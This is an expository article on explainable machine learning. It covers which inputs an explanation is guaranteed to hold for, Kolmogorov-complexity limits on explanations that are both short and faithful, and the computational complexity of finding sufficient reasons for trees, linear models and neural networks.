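# Explaining a Machine-Learning Model's Decisions Across All Possible Inputs

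## What it means to explain a decision, and for which inputs

Lenders, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who is likely to reoffend and which scans need a second look. Research in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) aims to explain why such a model decided as it did. This is difficult because a training procedure fits the model to past examples, rather than engineers writing its rules by hand, and the result may be millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. An explanation is a shorter account of the model's behaviour, such as a list of the features that mattered, a rule of thumb or a simpler model. Its usefulness depends heavily on which inputs it is true of, and two explanations with the same wording can be true of very different sets of inputs.

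### Models, features and the input space

A model is a function that takes an input and returns a decision. The input consists of features, such as a person's income, a word in a text or the brightness of a pixel. The number of features is the input's dimension. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, consider the simplest case, in which each of the n features and the decision are either 0 or 1.

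A small model of this form serves as a running example. A lender checks five yes/no criteria and approves a loan if the applicant meets at least three. With 1 for a criterion met and 0 for one missed, the applicant (1,1,1,0,0) meets only the first three, so the model approves the loan.

The input space is the set of all inputs the model could receive, whether or not they ever occur. The loan rule has 2^5 = 32 possible inputs, few enough to check by hand. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number. With 60 features, a computer that tests a billion inputs per second would need more than 36 years to test them all. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 784 features and 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A dataset of a billion different images would contain only one in every 10^227 of them.

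Almost all of those images look like static, and no scanner will ever produce them. The data distribution describes how likely each input is to occur in use. Nobody knows it exactly. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that even a good approximation is often infeasible to compute, so researchers commonly use a fixed dataset instead. But in high dimensions the dataset covers a negligible fraction of the input space, as Koriche and Bounia (2026) point out in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, and an explanation fitted to it can miss interactions between features that appear only outside it.

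### Four promises

For an input x, a model makes the decision f(x), and a reader uses the explanation to predict the decision g(x). The explanation can come with any of four guarantees about the inputs for which f(x) and g(x) agree.

1. It holds for this input: g and f agree on the one input in question, x₀.
2. It holds for a region: g and f agree on every input in some region that contains x₀.
3. It holds for typical inputs: g and f agree with at least a stated probability, say 99%, on an input drawn from the data distribution.
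4. It holds for every possible input: g and f agree on the whole input space.

The last promise implies the other three. The promise about typical inputs does not imply the one about this input, because this input may be an exception.

A guarantee about one input is easy to give but reveals little about other inputs. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal and that £45,000 would have brought an offer. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, observe that it need not tell anyone else what to change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, made this point precise by asking which additional models a recipient can rule out after seeing the explanation as well as the decision. If the model may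 be arbitrarily complex, explanations from several popular methods, including counterfactuals, rule out no pattern of decisions on a random sample of other inputs. These methods become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple, such as a decision tree of limited depth.

A region can be defined by distance or by a rule. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a ball, meaning all inputs within a fixed distance of x₀, and requires only low error there rather than none. As an example of a rule, Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose model rejects a paper because it runs to more than ten pages in type smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. That explanation starts from one paper but covers every paper that meets both conditions.

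The guarantee for typical inputs depends on the data distribution staying the same. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes a change in the distribution as a mixture, in which some share of cases now comes from a particular subset of inputs. Suppose an explanation fails on exactly 1% of a lender's applicants, all of them recent immigrants. The lender then opens a branch where a fifth of applicants come from the group on which the explanation fails, and the rest are distributed as before. The explanation's error rate at that branch is about 21%, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

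A guarantee about every possible input still holds under such shifts, but it has to cover images of static as well as photographs. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that this requirement is often so strict that the explanation lists nearly all the features and therefore explains very little.

How many inputs an explanation should cover depends on who is asking. A refused applicant mainly wants to know about one decision. If they plan to reapply next year, they need an explanation that holds across a region of inputs, since their age, savings and debts will all have changed slightly by then. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between customers, who care about what drove their own result, and developers, validators and regulators, who care about the model's overall behaviour.

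An auditor may need an explanation that holds for typical inputs or one that holds for every input. Error rates across groups depend on how the model treats typical inputs. Complying with a ban on using race requires something of every input, so two defendants who differ only in race but receive different scores are enough to show a violation. The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes how hard it was to audit COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers and journalists argued for years over its fairness without access to its internals.

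In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes people who build, certify or investigate a system, who need details of the model's inner functioning, from the crew, who need timely explanations that suit the operation. It also asks engineers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions the machine-learning component has to handle. An engineer certifying a system would therefore naturally promise explanations that cover every input within this domain. The domain is much larger than the neighbourhood of one input but much smaller than the set of 10^236 possible images. EASA followed the paper with a formal proposal for detailed specifications, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to 10 November 2025.

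### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes how the model reaches its decision on one input, while a global explanation describes how it decides across its whole input space or data distribution. A guarantee is local if it covers one input or the region around it, and global if it covers typical inputs or all inputs.

Koriche and Bounia illustrate the difference between local and global explanations with a lending model that looks at age, income and the ratio of debt to income. The model refuses a loan to an applicant who has little debt but an income below its threshold. Income alone is a good local explanation because the decision would be the same for almost anyone with that income. It may be a poor global explanation because, among people who earn more, the decision can also depend on debt, so both income and debt are needed to sort applicants into groups that the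 model treats consistently. Their global measure is the local one averaged over applicants drawn from the data distribution.

The word "global" is ambiguous, however. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses it for conditions that hold for every input. The later framework by Bassan, Huang and Katz includes both that version and an averaged one. Anyone offered a global guarantee should find out which kind it is.

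### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. *Explainability* gives the example of a scorecard for reoffending that uses three features: age at release, number of prior arrests, and whether any of those arrests was for a misdemeanour. A 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, gets one point, which is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts no new arrest. Anyone can see that her race and sex played no part. Researchers trained this scorecard on the same data as the commercial tools and reached similar accuracy. Small decision trees are readable in the same way, and so are generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. Any of these models can become too large to follow in practice, as a tree with ten thousand branches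 would be.

For models that nobody can read, researchers compute explanations after training, often just by feeding in inputs and recording the decisions. These explanations are usually called post hoc, and they include feature scores, local approximations, and surrogates (simpler models that imitate the original). A readable model, such as a scorecard, is its own explanation, so the explanation holds for every possible input. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model, somebody has to establish for which inputs the two agree.

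The terminology is not settled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for why it gave an output, and they note that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the two words in almost the opposite way.

### Fidelity and persuasiveness

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explanation agrees with the model it explains. It does not depend on people's opinions. An explanation can match a model's decisions and still give the wrong reasons for them. *Explainability* points out that a surrogate for COMPAS might learn to use a defendant's sex even if the original never did, because other features carry the same information, and that a close fit would not expose the mistake.

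Researchers who work on language models usually use the term "faithfulness" and contrast it with plausibility. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness as the degree to which it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a faithful account of a bad decision ought to sound unconvincing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical test, which is whether an observer who sees the model's answer can better predict what the model will do on related inputs when also shown the explanation.

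Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a much worse test. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers eight hard science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the text R1 generated before giving its answer, and others saw a defence of the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Participants rated the defence helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, against 56.5% for R1's own text, even though V3 had no part in producing the answer. There is good reason to doubt that R1's text is a faithful record either.

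The defence also made people accept more answers. They endorsed 74.0% of the right answers, up from 60.4% with no explanation, and 58.0% of the wrong ones, up from 54.2%. With 25 people in each condition, the difference for wrong answers is too small to rely on. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations of varying persuasiveness increased reliance on the AI's predictions without meaningfully improving average accuracy.

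### A short guide to complexity classes

Trying every input is feasible for 32 applicants but not for 2^784 images. To determine whether a faster method exists, we can use complexity theory, which classifies problems by how computing time grows with the size of the problem. For explanations, size means the size of the model together with the number of features. With n = 784 features, n² is about 615,000 steps, which is manageable, but 2^n steps would be far too many. Running time is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

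| Class | What it contains | An everyday problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Find the shortest route between two addresses on a road map |
| NP | Yes/no questions where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check | Can a school fit its exams into ten slots so that no pupil has two at once? (The proof is a finished timetable.) |
| coNP | Yes/no questions where a "no" has a proof that is quick to check | Does every possible seating plan for a wedding put two feuding guests at the same table? (One peaceful plan proves the "no".) |
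| Σ₂ᵖ (Sigma-2-P) | Questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" | Can a householder choose what to lock in a small safe so that no bagful a burglar takes from the rest is worth £1,000? |
| #P | Counting the solutions to a problem whose solutions are quick to check | How many seating plans keep all the feuding guests apart? |

Questions about explanations take the same forms. Asking whether the decision stays the same for every input in a region is like the wedding question, since one counterexample is enough to answer no. Asking whether a small set of features fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take, is like the householder's problem. Finding the exact share of inputs on which the decision stays the same is a counting problem.

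A problem is "hard" for a class if a computer can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Bassan, Amir and Katz write that complexity theorists widely believe P is strictly smaller than NP and coNP, both are strictly smaller than Σ₂ᵖ, and #P is harder still. Nobody has proved this, so "intractable" always means intractable if these beliefs are right.

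Hardness results also describe the worst case. Exam timetabling is NP-complete, yet a small school whose pupils mostly take the same subjects can do it on paper in an afternoon. The theorem rules out only a method that is fast for every school. Similarly, a hardness result for neural networks means that any fast method must fail on some networks and inputs. A bank can only find out by trying whether its own network is one of them.

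## Why a short explanation cannot match a complex model on every input

Even with unlimited computing time, the best explanation of a model might be too long for anyone to read. A model's decisions can be so irregular that every page-long explanation of them is wrong about some inputs. To prove this, we need a measure of how long an exact description of a model has to be.

### The shortest program for a model

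The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes f(x) for every input x. The lender's rule has low complexity because the program only has to add five numbers and compare the total with three. If the lender had instead tossed a coin to decide each of the 32 possible applications, there would usually be no description shorter than the list of results.

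Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No program can compute K(f) for every f, but the length of any program that computes f is an upper bound on K(f).

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function g that takes the same inputs as the model f, and counts it as readable if K(g) is below some limit. Rao's central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), there is at least one input x on which g(x) differs from f(x). The proof is short:

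1. Suppose that g agreed with f on every input. Then g and f would be the same function.
2. The shortest program for g, which has length K(g), would therefore also compute f.
3. But K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller.

Rao allows for a constant gap between the two lengths, but the proof does not need one.

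The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input. The difference in their lengths is a very poor guide to how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a model of 784-pixel black-and-white images follows a simple rule, except that it reverses its decision on one arbitrary image. A program for this model has to identify that image, which usually takes about 784 bits. An explanation that omits the exception is shorter by that amount, but it is wrong on only one of roughly 10^236 possible images. A function that reverses all of a model's decisions is wrong on every image, even though its program needs to be only a few bits longer than the model's.

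### Most functions have no short description

A counting argument shows that few functions have short descriptions. With n yes/no features there are 2^n possible inputs, and a function can output yes or no on each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. For the lender's five criteria, that is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. But there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 programs with at most k bits.

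Now let k be 2^n − 11. There are fewer than 2^(2^n − 10) programs of at most k bits, so they can compute fewer than one in a thousand of the functions. Every other function needs a program of at least 2^n − 10 bits. A table that lists the decision for every input takes 2^n bits plus a few lines of code, so for nearly all functions, no exact description is much shorter than the table. For the 784-pixel images, the table would have about 10^236 entries.

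Rao argues that for a random yes/no function, every explanation much shorter than the table of its outputs almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong, so tolerating fewer errors than that would rarely make a short explanation possible. The proof multiplies the number of short programs by the chance that a given program agrees with the function on at least three-quarters of the inputs. It holds for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

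Rao's claim that the result holds for explanations almost as long as the full table is too strong. An explanation could list the decisions for the first 60% of inputs and then give one answer for all the rest, whichever is more common among them. It would be wrong on at most 20% of inputs.

### Counting cells for smooth functions

Random functions are an unfair comparison, since most useful models treat similar inputs similarly. Suppose a model has d features, each between 0 and 1, and outputs a score that changes by no more than the largest change in any one feature. That is, its slope is at most 1 in the maximum norm. Suppose also that the explanation must give every score to within 0.1.

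One way to write such an explanation is to divide each feature's range into five intervals of width 0.2, which cuts the input space into 5^d cells. Every point in a cell is within 0.1 of the centre, so its score is within 0.1 of the centre's score. A table that lists the centre's score for each cell is therefore accurate enough.

This shows that 5^d cells are sufficient, but some functions have no explanation that is much shorter. We can show this by dividing the space into 4^d cells of width 0.25. In each cell, the score is zero at the edges and either rises to a peak of 0.125 at the centre or falls to a dip of −0.125. All these functions respect the limit on slope. An explanation accurate to within 0.1 must be positive at the centre of every peak and negative at the centre of every dip, so each pattern needs a different explanation. There are 2^(4^d) patterns, so by the same counting argument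 as before, most of them need about 4^d bits.

| Features (d) | Cells in a sufficient table (5^d) | Bits that some functions need (about 4^d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | about 1 million |
| 784 | about 10^548 | about 10^472 |

Rao proves a similar upper bound using straight-line distance. Rao also claims a lower bound for every smooth function, but a constant function is a counterexample because it is smooth and takes only one number to describe. Even if the lower bound were correct, it would grow only in proportion to d, not exponentially.

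Explaining a single cell takes only one number, whatever the dimension d, so an explanation of a small region can be short even when an explanation of the whole space cannot. But a cell of width 0.2 fills only 1/5^d of the space. Rao claims that explanations stay short for larger regions too, but does not account for storing a separate score for each cell in the region.

### Inputs that never occur

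Under the theorem about K(f) and K(g), a disagreement on any possible input counts, even if the input is an image of static. Rao also claims a version for average error, in which every explanation shorter than the model must make some mistakes on inputs from the data distribution. That version is false when the distribution leaves some inputs out. Suppose a lender uses a very complicated model, but a broker forwards only applicants whom the model will approve. The explanation "always approve" is much shorter than the model, yet it agrees with the model on every applicant the lender sees.

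Real data are rarely so restricted, but they may occupy only a small part of the input space. If only ten of 1,000 features vary, the table needs 5^10 cells instead of 5^1000. Rao extends this to data on a curved surface. For example, 1,000 pixels might all depend on ten quantities, such as the angle of a face and the direction of the light. If the model is smooth, the number of cells then grows with the dimension of the surface.

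Rao assumes that real data lie near such surfaces, an idea known as the manifold hypothesis, but does not measure the dimension of any dataset. Ten dimensions would still be a lot for a reader, since even the easy case, with ten varying features, needs 9.8 million scores. For a curved ten-dimensional surface among 1,000 features, Rao's formula gives roughly 10^25 cells at the same slope and error.

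### A network is no longer than its weights

The exponential bounds apply to the worst function in a class, and a trained network is never close to the worst. The network is itself a program, so its complexity is at most the length of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the length of the code that runs it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of a language model with seven billion weights. At eight bits each, those weights take up 56 billion bits. The table for an arbitrary yes/no function of 36 yes/no features would be longer. Each added feature doubles the length of the table but only adds some weights to the network's first layer.

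Researchers sometimes measure a network's complexity by counting its linear regions, but this count can be misleading for a similar reason. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As long as the same units stay active, the network's output is a linear function of the features. The network therefore divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each.

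N units have 2^N possible patterns of active and inactive units, but fewer can occur when the input has few features. With two features, ten units in a single layer draw ten lines across a plane, dividing it into at most 56 regions, compared with 1,024 patterns. With hundreds of features, there is no such limit. Suppose each of 100 units measures how far a different pixel is above half brightness, and the network outputs the sum. This network has 2^100 regions, or about 10^30, too many for anyone to list their formulas. Yet the sentence "add up how far each of these 100 pixels exceeds half brightness" describes it exactly.

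### Length and understanding

The weights also show why program length is a poor measure of understanding. They explain the model with perfect fidelity on every possible input, but nobody can read them. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading English nonstop at 238 words a minute would read about four billion bits a year. At that rate, 56 billion bits would take 14 years. Memorising them is even less feasible, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

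Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for readability but not sufficient. To the objection that a long text can be easy to follow if it is repetitive, they reply that a short program could then generate it. But a short program can also be unreadable. The code for a cryptographic hash function fits on a few pages, yet it scrambles its input so that changing one letter gives an unrelated result. If a lender approved every application whose scrambled form ended in a 1, an applicant could read the whole program and still have no idea what it would decide without running it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their analysis is limited because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

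An explanation's length also depends on what the reader already knows. "It looks like a spaniel" is a short explanation for anyone who has seen spaniels, but a program that recognises them is long. The formal theory counts the reader's knowledge as part of a program that translates between description languages, which has a fixed length in bits. Rao notes that this length becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. When an explanation is short enough to read, though, the translation program may be far longer than the explanation.

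The main theorem of Suzuki and Wang applies to models that produce text or images, usually with some randomness. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y in response to prompt x. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute these probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation in bits ≥ C(y|x),

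where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The first term is small when the model gives y a high probability. The inequality holds because anyone with the explanation can reconstruct y from a code of about −log₂ Q(y|x) further bits.

For example, suppose that a prompt asks for a particular poem, that no program under 5,000 bits can produce the poem from the prompt, and that the model outputs the poem half the time. The first term is then 1 bit, so a completely faithful explanation of the model's response to this one prompt takes roughly 5,000 bits and in effect has to contain the poem. Averaging over prompts, Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that performs well in a complex environment cannot have explanations that are both short and completely faithful.

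This is a strict notion of explanation, and the inequality doesn't meaningfully limit explanations of a yes/no decision, because a program of a few bits can output either answer. It also doesn't limit explanations that are slightly unfaithful, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations are incomplete.

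### How simple are trained networks?

Suzuki and Wang estimate that a 500-word page holds about 16,000 bits. An exact description of the seven-billion-weight model would have to be about 3.5 million times shorter than the weights to fit on one page. Whether compression on that scale is possible depends on how simple trained networks are.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how well a standard compression method shortens the list of a function's decisions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that a network with random weights should compute a simple function far more often than a complex one, because the rule for turning weights into a function is short.

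*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews this research and reports that ReLU networks with random weights have an exponential bias towards yes/no functions of low Lempel-Ziv complexity, for many ways of drawing the weights. The theory is incomplete because the general argument predicts that any strong bias will favour simplicity but does not explain why networks are biased in the first place, as *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out.

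A network starts with random weights, and training it on more data can make it more complex. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as minimising the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then, given the model, the data. Suppose a complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a crude shortcut but saves 0.4 bits on each training example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 25,000 examples, and the complex rule does after that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data as this theory predicts. A short explanation may therefore fit a model trained on little data but fail for one trained on more.

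*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links training to program length more directly. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights during training. The paper proves that, with a suitably chosen penalty, the network that minimises the total loss compresses its training data almost as well as any program could, in the limit of very complex tasks. Ordinary training may not find that network. If the task is complex, even that network will have a long description, and none of these results implies that a large language model could be described in one page.

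### Rao's trilemma for regulators

Rao concludes from the mathematics that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao assumes that people can understand programs only up to a certain length. If capabilities are unrestricted, some models will have a Kolmogorov complexity above this limit, and any explanation of those models that is short enough to understand will be wrong on at least one input.

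This assumes that greater capability eventually requires a longer program, but in principle it doesn't have to. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end would fit on a few pages, although no computer could finish running it. Programs that must finish in a limited time may well need to be longer, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. How much accuracy simple models lose in practice is a separate, empirical question.

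The argument also measures error by the single worst input, so one mistake about an image of static counts as much as mistakes about every applicant. The proof's lower bound on this error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is one wrong decision for a yes/no model and zero for a score that can take any value. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, so it does not support Rao's claim that the error becomes non-negligible as complexity rises further above the human limit.

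The trilemma is therefore a weak objection to actual laws. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory because, in Rao's summary, it requires systems to remain accurate while providing "sufficient transparency" and output that users can interpret. But an explanation that is right for 99% of applicants might well meet that standard, and the theorem doesn't rule out such an explanation. The objection would be stronger against a law that required "full explainability" for every possible input. Rao sensibly recommends that regulators specify how long an explanation may be, how much error they will accept and which inputs matter for each purpose.

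Rao also wants regulators to check that such requirements can be met before imposing them. A company could show that they are feasible by producing an explanation that meets them. If nobody can produce one, no general procedure can establish whether one exists, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may be intractable, as *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) proves for small sets of features that almost determine a network's decision.

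## Sufficient reasons: features that settle a decision whatever the others are

A short explanation can be exact if it covers only part of the input space. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values from one input that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The journal gave a sufficient reason when it explained that it had rejected a paper for running to more than ten pages in small type. Some researchers call sufficient reasons abductive explanations.

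### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let x be an input, S a set of features and z any other input. Write (x_S; z) for the input that takes the features in S from x and all the other features from z. Then S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in the input space.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to produce a different decision. Formally, S is a contrastive reason if, for some z, taking the features in S from z and the rest from x gives a decision other than f(x). So S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive reason.

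The lender approves the applicant (1,1,1,0,0) for meeting three of the five criteria. The first three criteria are a sufficient reason, because anyone who meets them has the three that the rule requires. A set that leaves out one of them is not sufficient, because the applicant would meet only two criteria if that one changed. The first three criteria are therefore the only sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed. Each of them is also a contrastive reason on its own.

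In terms of the four promises, a sufficient reason is a guarantee about a region. With yes/no features, a reason that fixes k of them covers one in 2^k possible inputs. The reason above covers four of the 32 possible applicants, and a reason that fixes 20 pixels covers about a millionth of all black-and-white images. Fixing every feature always gives a sufficient reason, but it covers only the input itself, so researchers look for reasons that fix few features.

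The region also includes combinations of feature values that never occur. If a model uses age and years in employment, a reason that fixes only the applicant's age of 19 has to hold even for a 19-year-old with 30 years in employment. A reason may therefore need more features than it would if it had to hold only for real applicants.

### Minimal reasons and smallest reasons

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Every smallest reason is minimal, but a minimal reason can have more features than a smallest one.

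Suppose a second lender awards 5 points for a high income, 3 for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a long-standing address, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. For an applicant with all four features, income and any one other feature guarantee approval. Each of these pairs is a smallest reason, since no single feature is enough. Job, savings and address together also guarantee approval, and dropping any of them breaks the guarantee. They therefore form a minimal reason, but not a smallest one, because they use three features instead of two.

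One decision can have a huge number of minimal reasons. Under the first lender's rule, the applicant (1,1,1,1,1) has ten, because any three of the five criteria settle the decision. If the lender instead had 101 criteria and required 51, an applicant who met them all would have about 2 × 10^29 minimal reasons, all of the smallest possible size. Bassan, Amir and Katz use a similar majority rule to prove that the number of minimal reasons can grow almost as fast as 2^n, where n is the number of features.

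### Finding a minimal reason by deletion

A simple greedy algorithm finds one minimal reason:

1. Start with S as the set of all features.
2. Go through the features in some order. For each one, check whether S would still be a sufficient reason without it, and if so, remove it.
3. After one pass, return S.

One pass is enough because removing features never makes an insufficient set sufficient. If S would have been insufficient without a feature early on, when it still contained many others, it would also be insufficient without that feature at the end.

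The order in step 2 affects the answer. For the second lender's applicant, suppose the algorithm tries to remove the address first. The remaining features guarantee 10 points, so it removes the address. It then removes savings, which leaves 8 points guaranteed, and has to keep job and income. If it tries to remove income first, the other three features guarantee 6 points, so it removes income and then has to keep everything else.

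The difference can be much larger. Suppose a guarantor is worth 99 points, each of 99 other criteria is worth one point, and approval requires 99 points. For an applicant who meets every criterion, the guarantor alone is a sufficient reason. An algorithm that tries to remove the guarantor first will return the other 99 criteria.

Whoever chooses the order can therefore influence which true explanation the applicant receives. Bassan, Amir and Katz call a feature necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it, and they prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone changes the decision. A company that would rather not mention a feature can try to delete it first, and the algorithm will leave it out unless it is necessary. The second lender's applicant has no necessary features, so the lender could truthfully give a reason that omits any one of the four. To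 find out whether a feature could have played a part, an applicant needs to know whether it appears in any minimal reason, not just the one they were given.

A program can also use contrastive reasons to find sufficient ones. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If it shared none with one of them, changing the features in that contrastive reason could change the decision while the set stayed fixed. The program can therefore collect contrastive reasons and look for the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. For (1,1,1,0,0), each of the first three criteria is a contrastive reason by itself, so a sufficient reason has to include all three.

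### Checking a reason

The greedy algorithm makes only one check per feature, but how long a check takes depends on the model. Checks are fast for points systems and decision trees. For a points system, we keep the features in S as they are, set every other feature to its least favourable value, and see whether the decision stays the same. For a decision tree, we follow every branch consistent with the values in S and see whether all the leaves we reach give the same decision.

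Barceló and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete for neural networks. It is in coNP because a single counterexample shows that the features are not sufficient, and running the network once is enough to verify it.

To prove that the check is hard, they show that a network of ReLUs can imitate any logical formula. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then:

- "not x" is ReLU(1 − x), which is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1;
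- "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 only when both are 1;
- "x or y" is the same as "not (not x and not y)", so it can be built from the other two.

Any formula can be turned into a matching network. If that network outputs 0 when every feature is 0, the formula is not always true. If it outputs 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that decision exactly when the network outputs 1 on every input, which means the formula is always true. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

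### Finding a smallest reason

For a neural network, finding a smallest sufficient reason is even harder. Barceló and colleagues prove that determining whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

They start from a problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. We are given a formula made of conditions joined by "or", such as "(a and b and c) or (not a and d) or …", and one of its conditions, say "a and b and c". Can we choose at most k parts of that condition so that, if they are true, the whole formula is true whatever the other variables are? To turn this into a question about a network, they build a network that computes the formula and give it an input that satisfies that condition.

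However, a sufficient reason might use variables from outside the condition, such as d. Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making k + 1 copies of the formula. The copies share a, b and c, but each has its own version of d and any other outside variable, and the network outputs 1 only if all the copies are true. A reason with at most k features cannot fix outside variables in all k + 1 copies, so in at least one copy, parts of the chosen condition must be enough by themselves.

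Among simpler models, the difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient reason varies. For a points system it is easy. Sort the features by how many points the applicant could lose on each, then keep them in order, largest first, until the remaining features can't change the decision. This also works for generalised additive models. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, even though checking any one set of features is fast, because there are so many sets to choose from. Smallest contrastive reasons are easier to find. Barceló and colleagues show that finding one takes polynomial time for trees and linear models and is NP-complete for networks.

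The difficulty also arises outside neural networks. A k-nearest-neighbours model has no weights. It stores its training examples and decides each new case by a majority vote among the k most similar ones. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that, with yes/no features, finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete when k = 1 and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for every fixed odd k ≥ 3.

Even a sufficient reason close to the smallest possible size is hard to guarantee. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) study networks with continuous features, which may vary only within a set distance of their original values. They prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to come within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the smallest size, for any ε above zero, where n is the number of features. With 784 features and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 14, so if the smallest reason had 20 features, an algorithm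 with that guarantee could return 280. These figures illustrate how weak a guarantee can be and still be hard to achieve, but they only give a sense of scale, because the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with n.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur also consider a much weaker kind of reason, which must preserve the decision only when the other features take one fixed set of values, such as all black. Checking such a reason takes a single run of the network. Finding the smallest one is still NP-complete, and approximating its size within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard. Faster checking alone would therefore not make the smallest reasons easy to find.

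### Reasons that hold for every input at once

All the reasons so far are local, meaning that each explains the decision on one input. Bassan, Amir and Katz define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every possible input, so any two inputs that agree on those features get the same decision. For trees and networks, finding the smallest reason is easier in the global case than in the local one, even though the global guarantee is stronger.

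| Question | Trees, local | Trees, global | Linear models, local | Linear models, global | Networks, local | Networks, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary (for one input, or for all)? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
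| How often does fixing this set preserve the decision? | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Bassan, Amir and Katz state the results for trees as results about free binary decision diagrams, a more general class in which branches can rejoin. But their algorithms for global reasons compare the paths to two leaves at a time and assume that only one path leads to each leaf, which is true of trees but not of all decision diagrams.

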